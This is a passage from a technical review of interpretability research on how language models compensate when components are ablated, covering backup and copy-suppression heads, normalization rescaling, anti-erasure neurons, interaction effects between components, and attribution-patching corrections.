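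Gupta and colleagues have a similar explanation for the IOI task. In their smaller models, the middle layers give the correct name a larger lead than it has in the output, and later heads reduce that lead. If those heads developed to correct an excess, they would also do less when an ablation removes the excess. In copies of four models saved at different stages of training, the excess and the correction broadly developed together. But this is only a correlation, since Gupta and colleagues did not intervene in training.

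### Compensation or irrelevance?

A component can be important even if ablating it has little effect. McGrath and colleagues even suggest that networks are more likely to withstand the loss of their more important components. If so, ranking components by the damage from removing them would systematically underrate some of the most important ones.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits, which only requires telling important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest. If one head contributes 2.0 and another 0.05, the first still stands out after the network has repaired 70% of its loss. But they acknowledge that repair can be complete on a narrow set of prompts, and circuit researchers often use such sets. In *MURANO*'s test, any cut-off based on the damage from removing the three name-movers together would have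 excluded them.

Comparing direct and total effects can reveal the problem for components like the name-movers, whose direct effect is large even though removing them does little, but not for components that act through later heads. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small attends to the previous token and passes on information that helps the induction heads find what to copy. It acts at an earlier position in the text, so it cannot affect the copied token directly. According to Wang's comparison of the weights, no other head has a stronger connection of this kind to any of the five main induction heads. Removing this head alone reduced the model's copying ability by 1.9%, and removing 24 other heads from the same community, none of them among the five, reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%.

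## Does the network react to damage, or was the compensation already there?

Nothing in a transformer registers that a component is missing, although the terms "backup" and "self-repair" suggest otherwise. A later head or neuron can respond only to the residual stream it receives. Its compensation is reactive if the later component does not respond to the removed component's signal in the clean run and switches on when that signal disappears. The compensation is standing if the later component responds to the signal all the time, so that ablation only shifts its output along an existing response curve.

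Compensation that was already there should be visible in an undamaged model, so a researcher could predict which components will hide the effect of an ablation, whereas reactive compensation would only show up after the ablation.

### Rescaling the residual stream

The simplest mechanism is the final normalization, which involves no later head or neuron. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have a larger effect on the output.

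Suppose the final stream is the vector (9, 12), which has a length of 15. One head contributed (4, 0) and the rest of the network contributed (5, 12). Let the correct token's logit be 15 times the first entry divided by the length. The logit is then 9, and the head's direct effect is 4. Removing the head leaves (5, 12), which has a length of 13, so the logit becomes 15 × 5/13, or about 5.77. If the length had stayed at 15, the logit would have been 5. Rescaling therefore restores about 0.77 of the lost 4, or 19%, although no other component changed its output.

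Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula, which can be rearranged as

$$\text{repair from rescaling} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and the second bracket is the logit that would remain without rescaling. Because rescaling multiplies the whole remaining logit, a small change in the stream's length can matter. If the remaining logit is 15 and the stream shrinks by 2%, the logit rises by about 0.3, which would offset 60% of the loss from ablating a head that had contributed 0.5.

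The stream does tend to shrink. Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor fell on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They argue that when a head strongly supports the right token, other components usually do too, so the head's output points roughly the same way as the stream. The output that replaces it usually doesn't.

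The paper estimates that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and again on the tokens where that effect is highest. Because some of the raw ratios were extreme, it caps each one between 0 and 100% and treats the result as a rough indication. The cap at zero raises the average because it ignores how much worse rescaling made some losses. In one place, the paper also describes the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. If the network repaired 60% of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be half of the repair.

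Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can widen the correct answer's remaining lead but can't restore that lead if ablation has put another answer first. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but they came to see the part due to rescaling as a side effect of how ablation changes the length of the residual stream vector.

### Neurons that erase less

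Late MLP layers often push down the logit of the top token, and push it down less after an ablation. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Anti-erasure requires the head to influence the neuron. If some earlier component drove both, removing the head would leave the neuron's output unchanged.

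To look for individual neurons that compensate for a lost head, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that layer compensated most, they picked the neuron whose direct effect rose most. This neuron typically lowered the correct logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation, although the layer as a whole usually raised that logit. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

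Different neurons compensate on different text. In the Pythia layer, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Picking neurons after seeing the result could also explain part of the pattern, because even if an ablation merely scrambled the neurons' outputs, the neuron that rose most would tend to have started low. Rushing and Nanda suspect that roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out, so a few anti-erasure neurons would be only part of what happens there.

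### Copy suppression

The clearest case of standing compensation is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied in *Copy Suppression*. This head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers already predict and that appeared earlier in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

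Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues gave the head inputs that each predicted a single token, and for 96% of the vocabulary its attention score was highest for the predicted token. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. When they removed everything from the head except this behaviour, what was left explained 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for web text.

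In the sentence about Mary and John, the name-movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers the right answer's score. Without the name-movers, the prediction is weaker and the head lowers the score less. McDougall and colleagues found that this head and head 10 in layer 11, which also suppresses copying, together account for 39% of the repair by later heads.

The suppression is plausibly useful in normal operation. Without the layer 10 head's direct effect, GPT-2 small went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, although McDougall and colleagues leave open whether the head developed for that reason. The same rule applies when a researcher removes the layer 10 head itself. The prediction it would have lowered reaches layer 11 at full strength, and the head there often lowers it instead. On the two-name sentences, the right answer would therefore still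 be suppressed, which is hard to describe as repair.

### Adding up the repair

Gupta and colleagues combine these mechanisms in a single equation for the IOI task. They ablate the retrieval heads, the heads that find and copy the correct name, and split the result into five terms:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

- $D$, the deficit, is the direct contribution to the margin that the ablated heads have lost.
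- $R$, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads lower the margin than they did in the clean run.
- $B$, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- $N$ is the change due to the final rescaling.
- $H$, the harm, is the fall in the margin that remains at the output.

In GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family as GPT-2 small, removing the ten largest contributors triggered 0.97 logits of repair. The backup response supplied 0.51, the release 0.32 and rescaling the remaining 0.14. The copy-suppression heads lowered the margin by 0.41 logits in the clean run, so the release had already used most of the 0.41 logits available to it. With twenty or more heads removed, the backup response was at least twice the release.

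The equation always balances, because Gupta and colleagues define $N$ as whatever the components' own contributions leave unexplained. It also doesn't separate compensation that starts in response to damage from compensation that was already there. An anti-erasure neuron was already opposing the answer in the clean run, but its change still counts towards $B$. The 0.51 therefore doesn't measure how much of the network switched on after the damage.

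Compensation also occurs when no component is removed. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads at 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits. The margin fell by only 0.54, because the weaker signal changed what the other components did.

### Why larger models lose more

Pythia-12B repairs much less of its loss than Pythia-410M, partly because it has less suppression to release. Copy-suppression heads lower the clean margin by about 1.1 logits (a quarter) in the 410M model, compared with 0.2 logits (5%) in the 12B model. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, releasing this suppression offset about 73% of the loss in the 410M model and little more than 10% in the 12B model.

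The models in between fit this explanation less well. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model. The rows below can be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Pythia model | Deficit $D$ | Release $R$ | Backup $B$ | Rescaling $N$ | Harm $H$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
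| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The 1B and 1.4B models recovered fully with almost no release. Nearly all of the recovery came from their other components. In models of 2.8B and above, neither release nor the other components contributed much.

The two sources also depend on each other. In the 1B model, a single backup head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from attention heads. When Gupta and colleagues held this head at its clean output, the margin fell by 0.10 logits, far less than the 1.02 in the table. When they also held the copy-suppression heads at their clean outputs, the margin was 0.82 below its clean value, about the size of the full deficit. A likely explanation is that the backup head normally restores the prediction of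 the right name, so the copy-suppression heads have as much to suppress as before. When the backup head can't respond, the prediction weakens and they suppress less. If so, the 1B model does have this mechanism, and the release in the table is slightly negative because the backup head made the mechanism unnecessary.

### Compensation as a fixed slope

Ahmad and colleagues make the strongest case that the compensation is already there before the damage. They point out that deleting an earlier component shows a later component's response at only one point, which isn't enough to tell whether the response is abrupt or gradual. They therefore changed the earlier component by degrees.

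They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the margin between "true" and "false". They then set a core neuron's activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

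where $m$ is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the original one, and $\lambda$ is the dose. If the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. A dose of +1 gives the clean value of 6, a dose of 0 gives 4, which favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 gives the partner's value of 2. On this scale, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2.

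At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the margin. To do so, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where they had adjusted the core by a matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. They report that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term, "own", is what the component contributes when the core favours neither answer, and $\gamma$ is the strength of its coupling to the core. For one neuron in Mistral-7B, both are about −0.4. The neuron therefore lowers the margin by 0.8 in the clean run, by 0.4 when the core is neutral, and by almost nothing when the core has its partner's value. A researcher who only neutralised the core would record 0.4 logits of compensation, although the neuron's linear response to the core had not changed.

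Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so their contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights and the other 16, which pass the core's signal on, relays. They chose all 81 directions for weights that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about the network as a whole.

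They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained from 65% of the variance in Mistral to 91% in Llama. This is a mild test because the new doses lie between the old ones. A curve through the three fitted points predicted the new measurements better than the line did, though the curvature was small. The result is still evidence against a component that stays flat until the core's signal has nearly gone and then jumps. But each measurement is an average over roughly 500 pairs, so if the component jumped at a different dose for each pair, the average could still be nearly a straight line.

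Ahmad and colleagues also compared the direction in which the core writes to the stream with the directions that each later component reads. Components with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. They take this as evidence that the coupling belongs to the trained network and isn't an artefact of the intervention. It doesn't rule out an abrupt switch, though, because that would also depend on fixed weights.

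Patrawala and colleagues found similar results for whole layers. They multiplied one layer's addition to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B by factors from 0 to 2 and measured the next layer's output. As the factor rose, the next layer's output opposed the addition more strongly, in an almost linear trend. At a factor of 0, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote partly in the direction of the missing addition. This could be a continuation of the same trend or a separate form of repair, and they caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it never reaches in normal use.

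Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the true-or-false experiments cover one task and one token position, so they also tried the method on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. They used two name-movers in layer 9 as the core and made each sentence's partner by swapping its names. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the line, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head in layer 10 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. Two backup heads did not measurably respond.

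The tenth head, the other copy-suppression head, had a curved response. It receives much of the name-movers' signal through the layer 10 head, and its response became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled that head. This is a useful check on the theory, but it also means that a response can look straight or curved depending on which other components are free to change.

### Is rescaling 30% of the story or 4.5%?

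Ahmad and colleagues report that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, compared with an earlier estimate of 30%. The two figures may not conflict, because the experiments changed the stream in different ways. Ablation usually shortens the stream. Giving a neuron its partner's activation replaces one natural value with another, which need not shorten the stream, and larger doses can lengthen it.

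The percentages also refer to different things. The 30% is the rise in the correct token's whole remaining logit, as a share of the removed head's direct effect. The 4.5% is the share of a later component's change that rescaling could cause. Suppose rescaling multiplies everything by 1.05. If the remaining logit was 10 and the removed head had contributed 1.0, rescaling restores 0.5, or 50% of the loss. Now suppose a later neuron's contribution went from −0.5 to +0.3. The same rescaling alone would have moved it to −0.525, a shift only 3% as large as the actual change and in the opposite direction.

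The 4.5% is the largest value for three selected neurons, and it comes from a dose far outside the natural range. The largest value at a dose of −1 was 0.6%. Rescaling can't change the sign of a contribution, so it can't explain why these neurons went from opposing the answer to supporting it. Rescaling can still make up for much of the loss when a researcher deletes a head, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend controlling for it in that case.

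The 14% figure for GPT-2 XL (0.14 of 0.97 logits) differs from the earlier ones because it is a share of the total repair and concerns the margin between two names. That margin is usually smaller than the correct token's full logit, so the same rescaling adds less to it.

### Straight lines and plateaus

A straight-line response does not rule out stable regions, where the output hardly changes until a disturbance is large, because a short stretch of an S-shaped curve can look straight. For example, a line through the points on $\tanh x$ at $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$ is off by only 0.014 at $x = 0.25$. At $x = 3$, the same line gives 2.77, while $\tanh x$ is 0.995 and almost flat.

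The responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured also flatten at larger doses. Only 10 of the 68 continue along their straight lines beyond a dose of −1, so the researchers claim linearity only between −1 and +1.

The output may not change linearly even between two natural activations. Janiak and colleagues also moved between the activations of real prompts, and the output jumped. They replaced the whole stream vector after the first layer, whereas Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons in the second half of the network and left the rest of the stream representing the original statement. Changing so few neurons disturbs the stream much less, and fewer layers follow to sharpen the response. Liu's language neuron shows that even one neuron can have a threshold, but the output switched to Chinese only when the added vector was about a third as long as the stream vector.

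### The backup heads

Copy suppression and anti-erasure fit the view that the compensation was already there, because the opposition is measurable before anything is removed. Backup heads are harder to explain this way, because they seem to do little until the name-movers are gone. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the damage from removing each one alone. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they instead ranked the heads by how much more each one mattered after the name-movers had been removed, the backup head ranked higher 94% of the time.

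A linear response can produce the same switch-like result. If "own" is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is −0.1, the head contributes nothing in the clean run, 0.1 at a dose of 0 and 0.2 at a dose of −1. The two terms cancel in the clean run, so the head's zero contribution there does not mean that it is uncoupled from the name-movers.

Five of the seven IOI heads that followed the line are backup name-movers. Ahmad and colleagues use the term "counterweight" too broadly here, applying it to any component with a negative slope, including some that never oppose the answer. For example, one attention direction in Mistral adds about 0.22 to the margin in the clean run and 0.39 at a dose of −1. Most researchers would call this backup, because the direction's support grows as the core weakens. A fixed slope can describe such a component, but the ablation can't reduce the component's opposition to the answer because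 it has none.

McDougall and colleagues found a possible source of the coupling in GPT-2 small's weights. When a name-mover copies a name, its output makes the backup heads attend less to that name, so removing the name-mover increases their attention to it. The signal doesn't seem to be the predicted name itself. Most backup heads responded about as much as before when the researchers removed the direction that represents the correct name from the change that reached those heads.

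Gupta and colleagues tested the direct route in the Pythia models by removing the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads while every other component still received it. The copy-suppression heads responded, as one would expect if they read the prediction directly. The backup heads' contributions stayed about the same or fell slightly, although they had risen when the retrieval heads were removed completely. The backup heads' response to complete removal must therefore depend on changes elsewhere in the network.

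This weakens the idea that one can find the backups by comparing their weights with those of the core, because that comparison covers only the direct route. It doesn't refute the straight-line law, which describes a component's total response by whatever route the signal arrives. Comparing weights worked well in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the slopes and the weights that determine where a head attends. But that result comes from ten heads in one model, and the direct route may matter more in GPT-2 small than in Pythia.

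Exchanging the names also doesn't test what happens when the name-movers' output is missing, which is the situation backup heads are named for. At every dose the name-movers still write something to the stream, and at a dose of 0 they write the average of their outputs on two sentences. A head that switches on only when it receives no name-mover output would therefore stay off throughout. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such a component. A direct test would scale the name-movers' output down to zero in small steps, on one sentence at a time, and record whether each backup head's contribution rises steadily or only as that output nears zero.

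## When do the effects of removing several components add up?

Removing GPT-2 small's name-mover heads and their backups together does far more damage than the two separate removals added up. Researchers call the difference an interaction. If effect(S) is how far the margin falls when a researcher removes the set of components S, the interaction between components a and b is

$$I(a,b) = \text{effect}(a \text{ and } b) - \text{effect}(a) - \text{effect}(b)$$

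It is zero when the effects add up, positive when the joint removal does more damage than the sum, and negative when it does less.

Suppose a model's margin is 1 when its remaining components are sufficient and 0 when they aren't. In the OR case, either a or b is enough. Removing one leaves the margin unchanged and removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. In the AND case, the model needs both. Removing either one lowers the margin by 1 and removing the other as well lowers it no further, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The table adds a third case, in which each component contributes half of the margin.

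| Case | effect(a) | effect(b) | effect(a and b) | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | ½ |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Additive | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Single removals give too little total credit in the OR case (0 for a loss of 1) and too much in the AND case (2 for a loss of 1). Shapley values, which come from game theory, always add up to the right total. A component's Shapley value is the damage its removal adds, averaged over every order in which the components could be removed. In the OR case, removing component a adds 0 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second. In the AND case these numbers are reversed, so the average is ½ in both cases.

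For a pair, the Shapley value of a is its own effect plus half of the interaction, or effect(a) + ½ I(a,b). Neuron Shapley, a method from 2020, applies this kind of averaging to the units of a network. If a unit has a value of ½, removing it alone could do none of the damage, half of it, or all of it.

### Three or more components

For a larger set T, the interaction is

$$I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, \text{effect}(A)$$

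The sum runs over all subsets of T, and removing nothing has an effect of zero. For three components, the interaction is the effect of removing all three, minus the effects of removing each pair, plus the three single effects. The effect of removing any set then equals the sum of the single effects and all the interactions within that set.

If any one of three components is enough to sustain the behaviour, removing one or two of them has no effect. All the pairwise interactions are zero and the three-way interaction is +1, so testing every pair would not detect it. The four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B come close to a four-way version of this, since the model collapses only when all four are removed.

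Nonzero pairwise results can also be ambiguous. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) gives an example from particle physics. When three measurements are strongly linked in pairs, the links alone can't show whether all three vary together or there are three unrelated pairwise effects. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small already form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impossible.

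### Interactions in the two-name circuit

Interactions in real networks are rarely exactly +1 or −1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured them in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit by replacing heads' outputs with those the same heads produce on a sentence where three different names each appear once.

The interaction was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, for all 36 pairs of one head that detects the repeated "John" and one that steers the name-movers. This fits the AND case, because removing the detecting heads leaves the steering heads with less of the information they use.

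The backup heads gave mixed results. Removing head 2 in layer 10 reduced performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name-movers were removed, an interaction of +0.26. Three other heads from the original list of eight backups had interactions with the name-movers of at most 0.02 in magnitude. They contributed about the same with or without the name-movers, so they did not behave like backups in this test.

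A positive interaction doesn't prove that two components can replace each other, either. Removing the copy-suppression head in layer 10 raises the margin by 1.25, but by only 0.62 if one of the steering heads has already been removed. The interaction is +0.63, even though the two heads have opposite effects on the answer. This is probably because the model favours "Mary" less without the steering head, which leaves less for the copy-suppression head to suppress.

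Interactions also explain why removing all 144 heads lowered the margin less than removing the 26 heads of the circuit. Removing the other 118 heads lowers the margin by 1.44 in the intact model but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, so the interaction between the two groups is −2.52. GPT-2 small's margin on such sentences averages about 3.6, so removing every head leaves the two names about equally likely, while removing only the circuit makes the wrong name more likely.

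### Finding AND and OR gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections in a circuit into AND, OR and additive gates. A gate is one component and the connections that feed it. They tell the gates apart using two interventions, noising and denoising. Noising replaces an activation in a clean run with one from a corrupted prompt, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the answer. Denoising does the reverse, which tests whether the clean activation is enough to restore the answer.

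In an AND gate, corrupting either input breaks the gate, so noising detects both inputs. Restoring only one has no effect, so denoising misses them. In an OR gate, corrupting only one input has no effect, but restoring one is enough to make the gate work, so denoising detects both inputs and noising misses them. Both methods detect additive inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore build one circuit with each method. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and additive if it appears in both.

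Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting one of the name-movers, head 9 in layer 9, in a clean run lowered the margin by only 0.29, while restoring it in a corrupted run raised the margin by 2.58. The head can recover much of the margin by itself, but the model hardly needs it when the other components are intact. This resembles an OR gate, where one active input is enough.

Chen and colleagues checked their labels on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two additive connections had a much larger effect than removing one. This is mainly a consistency check, because the labels already depend on how the output responds to similar interventions.

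AND gates usually combine heads with different functions. For example, the induction heads in this circuit need input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that attend to the previous token. OR gates almost always combine heads with the same function. Additive gates contribute the most to the output.

It's harder to say how common each gate is. If the noising circuit contains many more connections than the denoising circuit, the method mislabels some additive connections as AND. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving the two circuits the same number of connections, an assumption they couldn't verify. The proportions also depend on how they search for the circuit. One method found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds, and two others found far fewer OR connections. Including all three kinds didn't clearly help a circuit reproduce the model's output, but removing such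 a circuit did more damage, as expected if it contains more of the backups.

### Small changes add up better

Effects add up exactly if the margin depends linearly on the removed components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a limit on the interaction between one component and all the information that bypasses it. The limit is the product of how far the intervention moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves the rest, and how sharply the response curves. Halving both movements reduces this limit to a quarter, but only about halves the separate effects if the response is nearly linear. Interactions should therefore matter less when the interventions are small.

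If components did not interact, each head would get the same score from noising as from denoising. In GPT-2 small, the two methods' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the IOI task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15.

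Choosing similar prompts makes the effects add up, but it can hide components that matter. When the two names are only swapped, both sentences still contain a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition have little difference to detect. All four of the circuit's induction heads then drop out of the top 26.

Artificial test cases can also make additivity look more common than it is. Researchers test methods for finding circuits on transformers compiled from written programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found practically no interactions between components in 99 of them.

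### Redundancy in a small image classifier

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed single units and pairs of units from the 20-unit first hidden layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing some pairs did more harm than the two single removals added together. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the sixes after either single removal but got them wrong after both. Improvements could also exceed the sum. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on fives by 5.2 percentage points, while removing each alone raised it by 3.1 and 0.5 points.

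Meyes and colleagues conclude that some units represent the same features redundantly. They may be right, but they measured accuracy, which can show an interaction even when the effects on the margin add up exactly. If an image has a margin of 0.3 and two units contribute 0.2 each, the network still classifies the image correctly after losing either unit, but not after losing both. The interaction is +1 when measured by correct answers and 0 when measured by the margin.

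### Predicting the effect of many removals

The best evidence that effects can add up comes from *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024). Its method, COAR, removes many random sets of components for each input and records the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong one. It then fits a linear regression that gives each component a fixed score and predicts the margin by adding up the scores of the components that remain.

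One of their networks was ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters. In each of 100,000 trials, they removed a random 5% of the filters (about 1,100). They then tested the regression on new random sets of the same size. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual margins for this network and two others. The predictions in the last column use the effects of removing each component alone instead of the fitted scores.

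| Network | Components | Share removed | Fitted scores | Single removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |

A linear model therefore predicts a good deal, but adding up the results of single removals works less well. Interactions could explain the difference. Suppose a researcher removes each component with probability $p$. For a pair, the fitted score of a is then

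$$\text{effect}(a) + p\, I(a,b)$$

With $p = 0.05$, a component in an OR pair scores 0.05 and one in an AND pair scores 0.95. In a large network, the score includes a small share of the component's interactions with thousands of others, so it describes what the component does in a slightly damaged network, as in the test.

Based on the squared correlations, the fitted scores account for only 42% to 58% of the variation in the margin. They become less accurate as more components are removed. When Shah and colleagues removed 10% of ResNet-50's filters instead of 5%, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48. They suggest that a linear model may be too simple to capture the full relationship.

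Random removals are also a weak test of whether a regression accounts for small groups of backups. If three filters can replace each other, removing a random 5% of filters will remove all three only about once in 8,000 times, so a regression could miss the group completely and still predict most random removals well.

The scores did work for some non-random sets. Shah and colleagues used them to choose eight filters in ResNet-50. Removing all eight lowered the network's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. Adding up separate effects also worked fairly well for Yavuz's groups of 12 neurons.

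*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether including interactions improves on a linear model. They fit decision trees, rather than a regression, to a model's outputs under random removals, then extracted the strongest interactions from the trees. They applied this method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a set of exam questions. They could remove more heads with it than with a linear model, and interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers.

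They also ran experiments that removed parts of the input, such as words and image patches, rather than components. In these experiments, the linear model's accuracy levelled off as they collected more data, while their own model's accuracy kept improving. This suggests that the linear model's errors were not just due to a lack of data, at least for inputs.

### When opposing effects cancel

Even ablating components one at a time takes a lot of computation in a large model. In Chinchilla 70B, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations, and testing each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two situations where this estimate can be far too small and propose an improved method, AtP\*.

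The first is a flat response, as with Liu's neurons. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change in its attention scores makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. But a patch can change the scores enough to move the attention elsewhere. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

The second is cancellation. Suppose that patching a neuron removes a direct contribution of 2.0 and a later layer compensates for 1.8 of it, so the true effect is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the compensation by 10%, at 1.98, the estimated effect is 0.02. A small error in one of two large, opposing effects has made the estimate ten times too small, and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

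To deal with this, AtP\* calculates the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, a step Kramár and colleagues call GradDrop. This is like holding the layer at its clean output, so it can't compensate. AtP\* then adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

In a ten-layer version of the example, blocking the compensating layer gives an estimate of 2.0. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.02. The result is (2.0 + 8 × 0.02)/9 = 0.24, high enough for the neuron to be noticed. It is close to the true effect of 0.2 only by coincidence, since the same numbers in a 32-layer network would give 0.08. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide which components to test first by actual patching.

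In a test on Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts about cities and countries, two of the three neurons whose rankings GradDrop corrected most had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so most of each direct effect had been cancelled. The median ratio among components with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

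*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a different correction. The method first estimates the effects of all heads with ordinary attribution patching. It then flags the estimates that are likely to be wrong and adds a second-order term to them, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-ranked components to estimate how large a missed effect could be. This check assumes that effects roughly add up. Even a perfect estimate would only give the effect of patching one component in an otherwise clean run, which is zero for either member of an OR pair.

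### Removing the main components first

Gong and colleagues look for backups using conditional co-ablation, which starts from a primary set, such as the three name-mover heads. They ablate each of the other heads once in the intact model and once with the primary set already removed, then rank the heads by how much their effect has grown. With a as the primary set, the effect of removing b grows from 0 to 1 in an OR pair and shrinks from 1 to 0 in an AND pair.

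With one primary component, the growth in the margin effect equals the interaction $I(a,b)$. With a larger primary set, the growth is the sum of the interactions between the candidate and every subset of that set. The researcher gets this sum from two measurements per candidate, without calculating each interaction.

The ranking uses the whole output instead of the margin, so it can be computed without knowing the right answer. For each ablation, Gong and colleagues calculate how unevenly it changes the logits, giving more weight to tokens that were probable in the clean run. A change that raises all logits equally counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities the same.

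They also prove that some backups are impossible to find from measurements of single components in the intact model. A simple example shows why. Suppose a primary component $s$, a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$ all have an activation of 1, and the margin is

$$s + (1-s)\,b$$

While $s$ is 1, the margin is 1 whatever the value of $b$, so removing $b$ has no effect and its gradient is zero. The same is true of $n$, which isn't in the formula. Any score based on a component's activation, gradient and single-removal effect must therefore be the same for both. Once $s$ is 0, the margin equals $b$, so removing $b$ lowers the margin by 1, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

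The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time. In this example, the gradient for $b$ changes when $s$ changes slightly, so a researcher who varied both together could detect the backup without removing anything. The proof therefore does not rule out Ahmad and colleagues' approach of predicting compensation from gradual changes and from the weights.

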